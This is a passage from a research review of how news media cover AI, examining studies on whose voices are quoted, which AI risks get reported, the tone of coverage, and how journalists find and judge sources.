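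Several reporters at tabloids and online outlets had to meet traffic targets, which favour subjects that have drawn readers before. Companies supply plenty of material on those subjects. One journalist estimated receiving at least one email a day that mentioned AI. Some interviewees strongly denied writing stories from press releases, while others said they regularly did. University press offices have become more professional, but Brennen and colleagues judged that many still cannot match what companies provide.

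Some reporters also reuse quotations from other outlets' stories or from press releases. A tabloid technology reporter called this "bridging the line with stealing", because the writer changes the wording around information that somebody else gathered. If one reporter phones a scientist and nine others borrow the quotation, the scientist is counted ten times because of one call. Brennen and colleagues used the database's option for removing similar articles, but it could miss a thoroughly rewritten story. Some of the concentration they measured may therefore come from copying, and the totals may overstate how many reporters chose these sources.

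Reporters also struggle to find independent sources. One complained that DeepMind had "bought up everybody" in the field. That is an exaggeration, since the researchers found no company job for 129 of the 149 British scholars. But more than 60% of the British sample never appeared in the news, so a busy reporter may not know about them.

The interviews help explain journalists' habits but are a poor way to measure them. The interviewees were all British, and the researchers found them through bylines and referrals from other interviewees, so people who know each other may be over-represented.

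### Canada, where the stake was often public money

Research on Canadian newspapers suggests that a professor without a company job can still have a stake. Coding sources as either industry or academic hides this. *Entraîner l'actualité* ("Training the News"), a 2023 report by Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues, analysed 7,244 articles about AI published between 2012 and 2021 in *La Presse*, *Le Devoir*, the *Globe and Mail*, the *Toronto Star* and *Maclean's*. A program picked out the people and organisations named in each article, and the team interviewed 14 journalists.

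Computer scientists who work on AI were the leading experts in this coverage. No researcher the team classed as critical of AI appeared more than 40 times in the decade. Geoffrey Hinton appeared more often in the English-language papers and Yoshua Bengio in the French ones. Nearly 45% of the French-language articles ran in the business pages. The English data did not include each article's section.

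The scientists had more to gain than their job titles suggest. The federal government had invested more than $1.5 billion in AI, and the newspapers paid little attention to where the money went. Three members of the team wrote in The Conversation that many AI researchers hold or have held senior posts at the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which channels public funds to research chairs across the country. The three argued that these scientists speak for that network as well as for their field when they appear in the news, and that nobody holds them to account if their forecasts fail.

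They also reported that the experts in the coverage rarely discussed the technical side of AI, because machine learning seemed too complex for a general audience. If so, the scientists gave the stories credibility but shared little of their technical knowledge with readers. Counting a computer scientist as an expert source doesn't show whether that person checked a claim or merely appeared in the same story.

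The Canadian count also has weaknesses. Software that recognises names counts a passing mention the same as a long interview. "Critical" is the team's own label, and another team might have drawn the line elsewhere. Dandurand and colleagues also advised newsrooms to diversify their sources, and planned a database of social scientists for them to call. They were therefore in part recommending their own broad field, though, as Becker would have pointed out, this does not make the advice wrong.

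The meaning of a name count can change quickly, as Hinton and Bengio also show. Both are now among the best-known academics who take the large dangers of AI seriously, but for years before that they appeared in Canadian newspapers in coverage that mostly presented AI as good for the economy. They would rank high in a count of either period, but for quite different messages.

### Counts after ChatGPT

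The studies described so far are dated as evidence about coverage of frontier AI risk. The British and Canadian samples all end before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Nielsen, one of the researchers behind the British studies, acknowledges in the overview *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that such work generally predates the boom in coverage of generative AI, which produces text and images. The samples are still decent evidence of newsroom habits, which may have changed less than the technology.

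The best-known later count, Barakat's *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), examined *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024 and sorted the people in them by the sector they worked in. Commercial technology companies employed 67% of the people quoted and 61% of those mentioned. According to Barakat's longer report, *Selective Perspectives*, civil society organisations accounted for 6% of the people quoted and 3.5% of those mentioned. Musk and Sam Altman were the individuals the newspaper covered most often.

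The two studies covered different countries and kinds of outlet and used different coding rules, so the gap between her 67% and the British 33% does not establish that industry's share doubled in six years.

Barakat thinks it significant that people from industry were quoted as sources, not only written about. Her figures only partly support this. Industry's share was six points higher among people quoted than among people mentioned, but civil society's share was also higher, and by a much larger proportion. Some other group, possibly politicians, must have been mentioned often but seldom quoted.

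Barakat also noticed that several articles called people from technology companies "AI experts", while another called a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, an "outside expert". She takes "outside" as a sign that reporters see expertise as belonging to industry. But a reporter may use the word to tell readers that the speaker does not work for the company in the story, which readers of frontier risk coverage would want to know. Another article she cites, about competition with China, is harder to defend because it attributed worries over jobs and disinformation to "civil society groups and academics" without naming any of them. Readers could not look up who held these views or what else those people had said.

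Barakat's article gives percentages without the number of articles behind them, so readers cannot tell how much a few long stories might have shifted the results. The sample is also loosely defined. One of her examples is a story about a judge dismissing a lawsuit that Musk's social network, X, had brought against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that studies hateful posts. Stories like that add to Musk's total but reveal almost nothing about who explains AI to the public. Barakat works for The Maybe, a firm that campaigns on the politics of technology, and she wants newspapers to quote more people from outside the industry.

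*Concentrated, Corporate, and Camouflaged* (Tuasikal, 2024), a larger Indonesian count from the same year, was modelled on the British study. It examined 777 articles that five big news sites published between January and June 2024. Business supplied 55.6% of the 1,025 sources, government 16.4% and academics 13%. The AI industry was the subject of 58.9% of the articles.

The total number of sources may be the study's most revealing figure. If Tuasikal counted each source once per article, the average article had 1.3 sources, which means many had just one. A story with one source doesn't offer a second opinion, however wide the site's range of contacts. The British figures would mean something different if most of those articles had quoted four or five people each.

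Tuasikal also relays an earlier result from American newspapers, in which 64.7% cited business sources, 29.1% scientists and 23.6% experts outside science. These figures add up to 117.4%, so they must be shares of articles, many of which used several kinds of source. The American 64.7% therefore can't be compared directly with the Indonesian 55.6%, which is a share of people quoted.

The most recent study, Lee and Park's *Framing Generative AI* (2026), set out to examine quoted sources, among other things, in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, which American officials and executives read closely. Its abstract reports that the two newspapers wrote most often about generative AI's effects on society and the economy, and that they attributed responsibility for its ethical problems to society more often than to individuals. The abstract does not break down the sources by sector,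 so it cannot be used to check Barakat's figures.

No published study seems to have counted sources by sector in 2025 or 2026 coverage. This gap matters because stories about frontier risk now include evaluators such as METR, government testers and former AI company staff alongside academics and chief executives. These kinds of source hardly existed when the older studies were done. Their arrival may have reduced the companies' share of quotations, but it may also have increased the share from people with past or present ties to those companies.

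### What a tally misses

Former staff make the coding problem worse. Two of the five commentators in the Associated Press story of September 2026, Sarah Shoker and Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI. Coding by present employer, as Barakat did, would make Shoker an academic and Kokotajlo a campaigner. Coding by past employment would put both in industry and raise industry's share of the five by 40 percentage points. Neither choice is plainly right, because their inside knowledge comes from their past employment, but both now speak against OpenAI's interests on at least some questions.

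Counts of named quotations also leave out anonymous sources, as Schlesinger complained. A standard count would miss the people who told Reuters about evaluators' contracts, though they shaped that story more than most of the people quoted by name.

The most important limit of these studies is that counting quotations does not measure influence. If a reporter quotes a chief executive only so that three critics can rebut the claim, the executive still counts as an industry source. None of the studies recorded whose account came first or whether the other speakers argued in its terms, so none can identify a primary definer.

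None of these studies counted sources for another technical subject by the same rules, so the concentration in AI news may only reflect how newspapers cover technology in general. The closest comparison is the 2019 study's contrast between citations and mentions, but that compares newspapers with academic journals.

Finally, nearly all of the evidence is about AI in general. A story about a running shoe with AI in it will naturally quote the company that makes the shoe, and little harm is done if it quotes no one else. But when a story reports that a model can find flaws in banking software, a false alarm or false reassurance could be harmful. Such stories may rely more on company sources, because so few others have seen the evidence, or less, because reporters take more care over alarming claims. The existing counts combine many product stories with a few about risks, so their averages could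 hide either pattern.

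## Which AI risks reach the news, and in what tone

Researchers have to classify the content of news stories to find out which dangers readers hear about, because counts of sources cannot show this. In two of the largest studies, a language model did most of the classifying.

### Six kinds of harm in 27 countries

For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos searched GDELT, a database of online news, for English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 that contained any of 41 terms, such as "ChatGPT" or "facial recognition". They removed company blogs and outlets without a usable political rating, which left links to 163,314 articles. Most of these were behind paywalls or had disappeared, so the team retrieved the text of only 42,853. These articles came from 168 outlets in 27 countries, and 43% of them came from the United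 States.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then judged whether each article described an effect of an AI system, summarized each negative effect in one sentence, and assigned each summary to a category of risk. It found 47,731 negative effects in 16,312 articles. The table gives the share of those articles that mentioned each kind of harm, and one article can count in several rows.

| Category | Typical examples | Share of articles |
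|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, deception, election manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, damage to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Sexual deepfakes, hate speech, weapons instructions | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

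Existential risk ranked fifth of the six, appearing in 7.2% of the articles that reported some harm. About 1,180 articles mentioned it, just under 3% of all those the team retrieved. Some of the others were hardly about AI, since the search terms included "virtual reality" and "weapons system".

To check the model, two of the researchers sorted 1,060 summaries by hand and agreed with each other almost perfectly. GPT-4o agreed with them much less, with an average score across the categories (macro F1) of 0.60, where 1 would be a perfect match. The researchers therefore reported only the six categories in which the model had found at least 70% of the summaries that belonged there. They dropped six others, including structure and power, where the model found just 27%, so the ranking doesn't show how often newspapers reported worries of that kind.

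The model was worst at recognising summaries that described no harm from AI. It identified about 5% of the 97 such cases and put the rest in other categories, which inflated those categories' counts. It found 95% of the 38 summaries about existential risk, but only 75% of the summaries it labelled existential belonged there, which implies that it used the label about 48 times instead of 38. If it made the same error across all the articles, the true share about existential risk is nearer 6% than 7%. It also overcounted the four larger categories, by 15 to 21%, so the order of the categories probably stands.

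The prompt in the researchers' appendix mistakenly describes existential threats as "potential inequalities in accessing AI technologies", which looks like a copy of the entry for ethical impacts. The model still found nearly all the summaries that belonged in the category, so it seems to have relied on the category's name and ignored the description.

### Where the frontier risks ended up

The study spread frontier AI risks over several categories, so the 7.2% does not measure how much frontier AI risk gets into the news. Instructions for biological weapons count as content safety, along with sexual deepfakes. Cyberattacks count as criminal activity, which is grouped with privacy and copyright under legal and rights-related risks. Loss of control counts as an existential risk, and AI that speeds up AI research has no category.

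In a second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) again used GDELT, GPT-4o and the period from January 2022 to October 2024, but covered only the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They found 12,385 articles that reported a harm, and this time sorted the harms into the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications. GPT-4o did far better than in the first study, with a macro F1 of 0.90 on 300 hand-labelled summaries. It had fewer categories to confuse, though the test was also smaller.

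One of the seven domains, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", includes extinction and dangerous capabilities, but also chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break. Its share was 20.0% in the American articles, while the 27-country study found existential risk in 6.7% of North American ones. Someone could quote the first figure as evidence that the press is preoccupied with AI safety, or the second as evidence that it barely mentions the subject, though both come from the same researchers and the same months, and probably from many of the same articles.

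### Countries and political leanings

Harms from inequality, economic disruption and environmental damage appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles and 25.1% of the Israeli ones. Misuse by malicious actors, which includes hacking and disinformation, ranged from 31.1% in the United States to 38.6% in Australia and was the most common category in Britain. Allaham and colleagues found statistically significant differences between countries in every category except privacy and security. However, even small differences can be significant with thousands of articles, and their test treats each article as independent although the articles came from 105 outlets with their own habits. The English-language press is also only part of the press in India, Israel and South Africa.

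To compare outlets by political leaning, the team took ratings from Media Bias Fact Check, a website that grades outlets, and used only the 7,893 American articles. Right-leaning outlets mentioned malicious use in 43.1% of their articles, compared with 36.2% for left-leaning outlets. They also mentioned discrimination and toxicity more often, in 36.1% of articles compared with 24.9%. On discrimination, right-leaning outlets reported that chatbots were biased against conservatives, while left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour and on a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match.

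The two sides also differed on safety. In the examples the researchers quote, left-leaning outlets wrote about ChatGPT's "crude guardrails", while right-leaning ones wrote about annihilation and losing control of civilisation. These are selected quotations, and only about 460 of the articles came from right-leaning outlets. The 27-country study offers some support, because existential risk appeared in 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% of those from left-leaning ones. Its figure of 23.1% for right-leaning outlets in Australia and New Zealand is too unreliable to use, because the team had very few such articles. The published percentages would fit three articles out of 13.

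Both samples end before Donald Trump's second term, in which his adviser David Sacks has attacked warnings of this kind. Right-leaning outlets may have changed their coverage since.

### Whether sources set the tone

If sources define problems, news coverage should portray a technology differently depending on who explains it. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) tested this in *Disappointment or hype*. They took articles published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between 1 July 2021 and 30 June 2022, and kept the 208 that dealt with AI in the headline or first paragraph. Three graduate students coded each article on 40 variables. Their agreement was generally above 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

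The coders recorded whether an article focused more on benefits or costs, and whether the people it cited had a stake in the specific product discussed. A university researcher describing her own system counted as having a stake, even if she did not work for a company.

| Who the article cited | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
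| People with a stake, and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |
| All articles | 208 | 46% | 37% |

The gap between 71% and 12% is far too large to be chance, and differences between the newspapers cannot fully explain it. The *Wall Street Journal* supplied nearly half the sample and was the most positive of the three, with 58% of its articles mainly about benefits, against 38% at the *New York Times* and 29% at the *Washington Post*. If each newspaper's general outlook explained everything, about 58% of the articles in the first row would be positive even if the *Journal* had published all 52 of them, and about 29% in the third row would be positive even if the *Post* had published all 41. The actual figures lie outside both limits.

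The subject of the story is harder to rule out, because it can determine both the sources and the tone. A reporter calls the company about a product launch and the lawyer about a wrongful arrest. *AI hype in journalism* describes a change that fits this explanation, with reporters relying on government officials when the topic was automation and on technology executives once it became "AI". The third row also includes articles that cite nobody, some of which may be opinion pieces. One item in the sample was a *Washington Post* essay by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's ethical AI team.

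Journalists can also be critical without quoting a critic. Costs still dominated in 11 of the 52 articles that cited only people with a stake, because the journalists added their own objections. This happened in 38% of such articles at the *New York Times* and 7% at the *Wall Street Journal*.

Job titles were a poor guide to tone. Of the articles that cited company people, 51% were mainly positive, compared with 43% of those that cited researchers and engineers outside companies. Vicsek and colleagues explain that many of these outside experts were describing things they had built. As with Canada's publicly funded scientists, a university post did not make them disinterested. Only 32 articles cited former employees, and 56% of those were mainly about costs, as were 63% of the articles that cited politicians and officials. Only eight articles cited activists, and seven of those were mainly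 about costs.

The result does not apply straightforwardly to frontier risk. In 2021 and 2022 developers mostly promoted their products. A chief executive who warns that his own model is dangerous also has a stake in it, but the study would classify an article built on that warning as mainly about costs. It gives reason to expect that a story with no outside source will follow the account it is given, whether positive or negative, but nobody has tested this on warnings.

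The three newspapers rarely discussed frontier dangers. More than half of the articles mentioned AI's technical shortcomings, such as clumsiness and errors, but only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. "Superintelligence" hardly appeared, and writers who mentioned it tended to criticise it as overhyped.

### Machines with minds, and a future nobody chose

Tone also depends on grammar. "ChatGPT wrote the essay" presents the software as an actor, and "ChatGPT believes the essay is good" presents it as having a mind. Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026), in *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, measured how often journalists do either. They collected 18,032 articles published between 2022 and 2024 by 15 outlets in Europe, Asia, North America and the Middle East, and found 1,631 that centred on language models. A parser identified the 2,188 sentences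 in which a model was the subject, and people coded those by hand.

Of the 1,631 articles, 45.5% presented the model as an agent, but only 8.8% attributed something like a mind to it, and none attributed feelings. Attributions of a mind varied by outlet, with higher rates at the *New York Times*, Singapore's *Straits Times* and the news agency AFP, but not by region. Nguyen and Wischnewski caution against treating all such language as hype, since calling chatbots "bullshitters" also attributes a kind of mind to them. Only about 6% of the coded sentences denied that the model had agency.

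The coding does not record whether a metaphor is fair. This matters for stories about loss of control, where the question is what a system was doing and why. OpenAI called its models "hyperfocused", a word as psychological as the "rogue" in DW's headline.

According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023, looking for an assumption that a tally of costs and benefits would miss. They found less hype than critics allege, but a recurring assumption of "open-ended technological inevitability", the idea that AI will certainly transform society although nobody knows how. All three newspapers also compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change.

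Magalhães argues that this served the technology companies, even when the articles were critical, and that journalists should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance. That is a political judgement, and he concedes that the companies have the power to make AI hard to avoid. But his point resembles what Hall and colleagues found in the British argument about immigration numbers. Some people who warn that AI might kill everyone accept that somebody will build it and propose building it more carefully, while others do not accept this and campaign to stop or slow development.

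### Hype, caution and doom

Researchers and critics have variously called this coverage uncritical, cautious and obsessed with doom. Nielsen calls it uncritical, citing among other sources a 2023 paper in which Saba Rebecca Brause and co-authors reviewed 30 published studies and found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". Given the paper's date, nearly all the coverage behind it must predate ChatGPT. Positive coverage also isn't necessarily uncritical. A reporter may check the facts in a favourable article, or repeat a company's claim unchecked in a frightening one.

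Vicsek and colleagues' sample of three newspapers also predates ChatGPT, by five months, but they reached the opposite conclusion, partly because of how they defined hype. Their definition requires both grandiose, optimistic language and an increase in coverage. Few articles used such language, and the number of articles had fallen since 2019. The definition leaves out exaggerated fear, which they say later research should include because catastrophic stories seem to have multiplied after ChatGPT.

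Evidence for the third complaint comes mostly from the months just after ChatGPT's release. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* objects that the public is getting "the science-fiction version of the AI story", and quotes Nicholas Diakopoulos on the "Hollywood-ification" of public understanding. Diakopoulos also co-wrote the two large counts that found such stories to be a minority. The two positions are compatible, because a few dramatic stories can be memorable. Pictures may exaggerate the impression less than critics suppose. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs*, by Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, examined 818 images from AI articles in six German print outlets and found more people than robots.

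Headlines are gloomier than articles. Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins studied British headlines from the first five months of 2023 and found that "impending danger" was the most common theme, appearing in 248 headlines, or 37% (cited in Horváthová, 2025, *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*). That theme covers more than extinction, and editors write headlines to attract readers.

Horváthová's own work is a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, so it has less standing than the peer-reviewed studies, but it is unusual in dealing only with the extinction story. She asks who promotes that story in the British press, using articles from the six months after ChatGPT's release. Her background chapter, which draws on Gebru and Émile Torres, traces the idea to a circle of wealthy technologists and the philosophers they admire. She then closely analyses the language of selected articles,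 adding more until she finds no new themes. Because she did not choose the articles at random, her analysis can show that a kind of speaker is present and how an article treats them, but not how common they are. She states her left-wing politics and her scepticism about the media's independence, and she counts autonomous weapons as part of the extinction story, which many researchers would not.

An imaginary article shows how researchers can honestly reach all these verdicts. Its headline is "AI could end humanity, warns chatbot boss". Twelve of its 15 paragraphs describe how the company's new model helps doctors, two give the warning, and in the last a professor says that the model invents facts. A study of headlines would record danger, while coders who weigh the whole text would record mainly benefits. The 27-country study would count it as one article in the existential category, the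 same as an article entirely about extinction. *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies* (Graves-Sandriman, 2026) proposes four shared categories so that researchers can compare their results, but the existing studies each used their own.

Averages over long periods also hide bursts of coverage. In a pilot study, Horváthová found that a single event could dominate the headlines for months, and that many articles containing her search terms mentioned the theme only in passing. The 7.2% figure for existential risk is an average over 34 months. It would be the same whether the subject appeared at a low, steady rate or led the news for a few weeks in 2023 and then almost vanished, but lawmakers would have noticed the second pattern much more.

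## How reporters find sources and what they know: surveys and interviews

Researchers can count the sources and topics in published stories, but to learn why a reporter phoned one person and not another, or whether the reporter could judge the answer, they have to ask reporters. Most researchers who have done so asked about AI in general, so their results apply only indirectly to frontier risk.

### What 90 journalists told the Pulitzer Center

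The survey that reached the most countries comes from the Pulitzer Center, an American non-profit that funds and trains journalists. *From Hype to Reality*, by Fermiano and Goerg, describes the study, which ran from June to September 2024. They interviewed 12 experts on AI and society, and invited journalists by email and social media to fill in a questionnaire offered in five languages. Ninety journalists in 32 countries responded. Twenty-one worked in the United States, and 16 countries had one respondent each. Nearly half of the respondents were freelancers, and half had written at least one story about AI.

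The table gives their main sources of information on AI. Respondents could choose several, and the numbers of people follow from the published percentages.

| Source of information | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| News sites | 63% | 57 |
| Academic journals | 49% | 44 |
| Posts by scientists or academic institutions | 42% | 38 |
| Posts by news sites | 38% | 34 |
| Posts by technology companies | 32% | 29 |
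| Reports by non-governmental organisations | 32% | 29 |
| Technology industry publicity | 31% | 28 |
| Posts by non-governmental organisations | 27% | 24 |
| Posts by influencers in the field | 26% | 23 |

These are the places where journalists learn about AI, which may differ from whom they quote. Only about five respondents wrote in that they talk to AI sources directly.

The table also does not show how many respondents used company material directly. Some probably ticked both company posts and industry publicity, but Fermiano and Goerg do not report how many, so the number who used at least one of the two is between 29 and 57, or 32% to 63% of the sample. Company material also reaches journalists second-hand, through the news sites at the top of the list.

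The 12 experts distrusted the mainstream coverage that the journalists relied on most. One complained that reporters take what big technology companies tell them and "just echo what someone says". Another said reporters who already knew they were supposed to worry about a system would call and ask for a quick explanation of why it was bad. This way, a critic's claim can be published with as little checking as a company's.

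Fermiano and Goerg then asked respondents what stops journalists in their region from reporting on AI in depth. A lack of training came first (53%), followed by a lack of understanding of basic AI concepts (51%), the apparent complexity of the subject (40%), weak newsroom support (39%) and difficulty getting data or sources (34%). The 51% is the share of respondents who saw this problem among the journalists around them, not the share of journalists who don't understand AI, and respondents may have judged their colleagues more harshly than themselves.

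When asked what help those journalists need, 60% of respondents chose training in basic AI concepts, 57% chose training in accountability reporting (investigating the harm AI systems do and who is responsible), and 56% chose money for long projects. Fewer chose introductions to expert sources (38%) or reading material for self-teaching (18%).

### What an opt-in sample can support

Fermiano and Goerg did not draw their 90 respondents at random, because no list of all journalists exists, and people chose for themselves whether to answer. In a random sample of that size, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, but that margin would not account for bias from self-selection. Journalists who follow the Pulitzer Center and take the time to answer a questionnaire about AI are likely to care about AI already. Fermiano and Goerg acknowledge this and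 warn against generalising.

The share who read academic journals, 49%, is probably too high for journalists in general, because the more interested ones were likelier to answer. The reliance on news sites is more believable, since less interested journalists are unlikely to rely less on the news and more on research papers. The survey probably overstates demand for training, because the Pulitzer Center offers training and grants and ran the survey to plan its programme.

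Small differences in these results are not meaningful. For example, company posts and industry publicity differ by only one respondent. The regional results are weaker still, since the 57% of South American respondents who used academic journals were four people out of seven.

The survey provides little information about frontier risk. Fermiano and Goerg asked which AI topics the media report most, and disinformation (68%) and industry breakthroughs (51%) led a list of ten. The list included warfare and border control, but not extinction, hacking or biological weapons. Some of the experts listed a focus on existential risk as a misconception among journalists. Those experts worked mainly on digital rights, governance, ethics and the media, and none had a background in testing models for dangerous capabilities, so their remark is best read as a view about priorities.

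### How one statement becomes many stories

When journalists learn about AI mainly from other journalists, a few newsrooms can shape what the rest believe. Asked which global outlets do strong AI reporting, 27% of the respondents named the *New York Times* and 18% named *Wired*, while no other outlet was named by more than 11%. Even a large newspaper may have few reporters on the subject. Cade Metz, who covers AI for the *Times*, recalled in The Objective's *Should journalism have an industry-wide ethics policy for covering artificial intelligence?* that when ChatGPT appeared he was "essentially the only reporter covering this stuff" at the paper.

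Suppose a company announces that its new model can find flaws in hospital software. A news agency runs the statement, 30 sites publish the agency's copy, and a reporter at a regional paper sees the claim on six of them. She has only the company's statement as a source, though she may feel that she has six confirmations.

Suppose a reporter initially thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. Suppose also that a competent outside check would confirm a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. If one check confirms the claim, its probability rises to 80%. If three independent checks confirm it, the probability rises above 98%, but three stories that rely on the same check leave it at 80%. If nobody checked the claim, its probability stays at 50% however many sites carry the story.

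Quoting outsiders doesn't always solve the problem, because some reporters copy the quotations from other outlets, as British technology journalists admitted in the 2019 interviews.

Competition between newspapers covering the same risk can also bring in new sources. For *Changes to the amplification of risk information within the British press*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Kent, Rooke (2020) interviewed 20 journalists who had covered health, science and environmental risks for British newspapers. They recalled that in the 1980s and 1990s, when one newspaper broke a story about a risk, its rivals had their own reporters pursue it through their own contacts. Each newspaper wanted something the others lacked, so a second story might well include a second source.

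The same interviewees said that speed mattered more by the 2010s. One said that a newspaper that publishes ten seconds before the others has "scored", and that it had become very hard to find anything new because every source was on the web. University press offices were sending out releases that read like half-written stories, and reporters who were short of time used them. Rooke's account is based on people's memories, and older journalists may remember their early years too fondly. But the young writers he interviewed also complained of a reliance on press releases.

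Social media adds to the rush. Charlie Warzel, a staff writer at *The Atlantic*, told Straight Arrow that journalists show a "swarming effect" because, when a subject fills their own feeds, they think the whole world is discussing it.

### Specialists, and reporters from other desks

Rooke also provides the longest-term evidence of what happens when reporters without scientific training cover a technical danger. He analysed 63,423 articles about risk that British national newspapers published between 1985 and 2017, and used the interviews to explain the changes he found.

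Most routine stories came from specialists on science, health or environment desks, who understood science as enthusiasts do. When a scare grew, reporters from the politics, consumer and rural affairs desks joined in. The interviewees said that these newcomers broadened the coverage but also made it more sensational and political. In summer, when parliament was away, political reporters wrote risk stories of their own. The interviewees were specialists judging reporters who had moved into their field, so their account should be treated with some caution.

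The newcomers' instincts were sometimes right. One interviewee said that reporters began to cover mad cow disease accurately when they saw that ministers were acting more for farmers and industry than for the public. This political knowledge led them to doubt assurances that turned out to be false. A few years later, similar suspicion of official reassurance helped to spread the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism. *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, had published the paper behind the claim, and two interviewees said that this made the story very hard to turn down. Asking who gains from a claim is a good way to decide what to investigate, but reporters still have to check whether the claim is true.

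Rooke found that coverage became more tentative after MMR. In a sample of 1,490 highly charged stories, the margin by which expressions of uncertainty outweighed expressions of certainty grew from 16.6% in 1995–2004 to 48.9% in 2005–2014. He attributes this mainly to reporters starting to quote academics more than pressure groups, since academics speak more tentatively.

Practical changes made academics easier to quote. In the 1980s a reporter with a few hours to write a story often couldn't reach a scientist by phone, but could find campaigners in the pub. One interviewee remembered the head of the national electricity board drinking in Fleet Street with people from Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth. Mobile phones and email later let reporters reach professors quickly, and universities hired press officers who wanted coverage. Reporters also feared Ben Goldacre, a doctor whose *Guardian*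 column, Bad Science, criticized misleading stories by name.

Availability probably matters as much in stories about frontier AI, where campaigners can talk freely and some evaluators under contract cannot.

Another interviewee explained that under British press rules, a story that correctly reports an academic saying that eating cheese causes cancer is accurate, even though the claim is false. Similarly, attributing every claim in a story about AI to a company protects the reporter, but readers still do not learn whether the model can do what the company says.

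By the 2010s, falling revenue had shrunk science desks. An experienced journalist complained that young colleagues had science degrees but could not read a graph or compare two data points. The young writers partly agreed. One said their courses told them to be aware of statistics but didn't teach them how to do any, and another most wanted a mentor. A science degree may give a reporter knowledge of a field without the skill to question a claim.

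### What each beat brings to an AI story

A story about frontier AI can go to any of several news desks, each with part of the knowledge needed to cover it. What follows is inferred from the nature of the work, because no survey seems to have asked reporters from different desks to check the same AI claim.

A security reporter will want to know whether anyone else has reproduced a flaw that a model reportedly found, and knows independent researchers who might try, but may not think to ask how many hints the model received. A health reporter has seen many promising laboratory results come to nothing, which is useful background for a claim that a model gives good answers about viruses, but may not know how researchers build tests for chatbots. An economics reporter is used to forecasts that depend on their assumptions, and claims that AI will speed up AI research are largely forecasts of that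 kind.

Climate reporters have watched technology companies make promises and abandon them. The Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026* (2026) summarises a March 2026 conference at which Akshat Rathi, who covers climate for Bloomberg, said that the companies now selling AI had earlier pledged to reach net zero emissions by 2030 and have since stepped back from that pledge. His knowledge helps him judge whether a company will keep its word on safety, but not whether a model is dangerous.

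Few reporters can fill these gaps from their own education. A 2017 International Center for Journalists survey of more than 2,700 journalists found that 5% of the news workforce had a degree in technology. Cifliku and Heuer (2026) cite that figure as background in *They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can*, which reports on their interviews with 21 local journalists in western Germany between June and August 2025.

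Cifliku and Heuer studied how local journalists without technical expertise use AI and data, not how journalists cover AI. Their interviewees wrote about subjects such as politics, health and education, and had 19 years' experience on average. The researchers asked each to imagine investigating local crime using hundreds of police press releases. Several said they would avoid such a job, and one would not have known how to begin. One interviewee would stay away from data-heavy subjects unless a press office supplied exact figures, and another usually asked experts what the statistics showed.

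These answers apply to frontier AI because a system card consists largely of test scores, and a reporter who leaves numbers to the press office will probably accept the developer's interpretation of them. The interviews don't show how the same people would judge a claim about hacking or loss of control. They also can't show how common the difficulty is, because the researchers sought people without technical skills.

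Three of the 21 used AI tools to find sources or experts. Some names appear far more often than others in the text chatbots learn from, so chatbots may well suggest people whom reporters already quote. If this practice spreads, it could narrow the range of sources further, though nobody appears to have measured this.

### When the experts disagree

For *Navigating the AI Hype*, Kuai (2025) interviewed 18 Chinese journalists between February and September 2024. Eight covered general news, and the others had beats such as finance, education or technology. Their stories about AI usually followed an event, such as a summit, a product launch, a fraud or a new regulation. The journalists valued people in industry for being close to the work, but often preferred academics, who were easier to reach and offered deeper analysis.

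One journalist at a national broadcaster's online service told Kuai about forums where some experts said AI was far from being a threat and others said safety rules were urgent. The journalist found it hard to work out who was right, so the newsroom sometimes left out some views, especially those that seemed radical and were hard to verify.

Favouring the view that sounds less extreme is a reasonable way to keep nonsense out of the news, but it also means that journalists take sides in disputes they can't judge. With extinction risk, this would favour the people who see no danger. An editor who wants a dramatic headline would favour the other side, with just as little knowledge.

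Chinese politics also shapes these decisions. Several of Kuai's interviewees said they were inclined to present AI positively, in line with national strategy, and one said that critics who raise worries should propose solutions. Small newsroom budgets and a shortage of talent also limited reporters' chances of holding AI companies to account, according to researchers who followed popular AI stories on the social media app WeChat for four years and wrote about them in Sixth Tone, a Chinese magazine published in English.

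The situation in Germany is similar, according to Svea Eckert, a technology journalist at the public broadcaster ARD who is spending a year interviewing colleagues about their AI coverage. In *Covering AI* (2026), an interview by the European Science-Media Hub (ESMH), she said that many newsrooms were "still struggling or improvising", though there was good work in some places. She had found in her interviews that the speed of the news conflicts with the time it takes to understand the technology. She also said that specialists who cannot explain themselves to a general audience are of little use to a mainstream newsroom.

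### What reporters told each other in 2026

Reporters who specialise in AI disagree about how to cover it. The Objective, a site about journalism, asked several of them about this in the spring of 2026.

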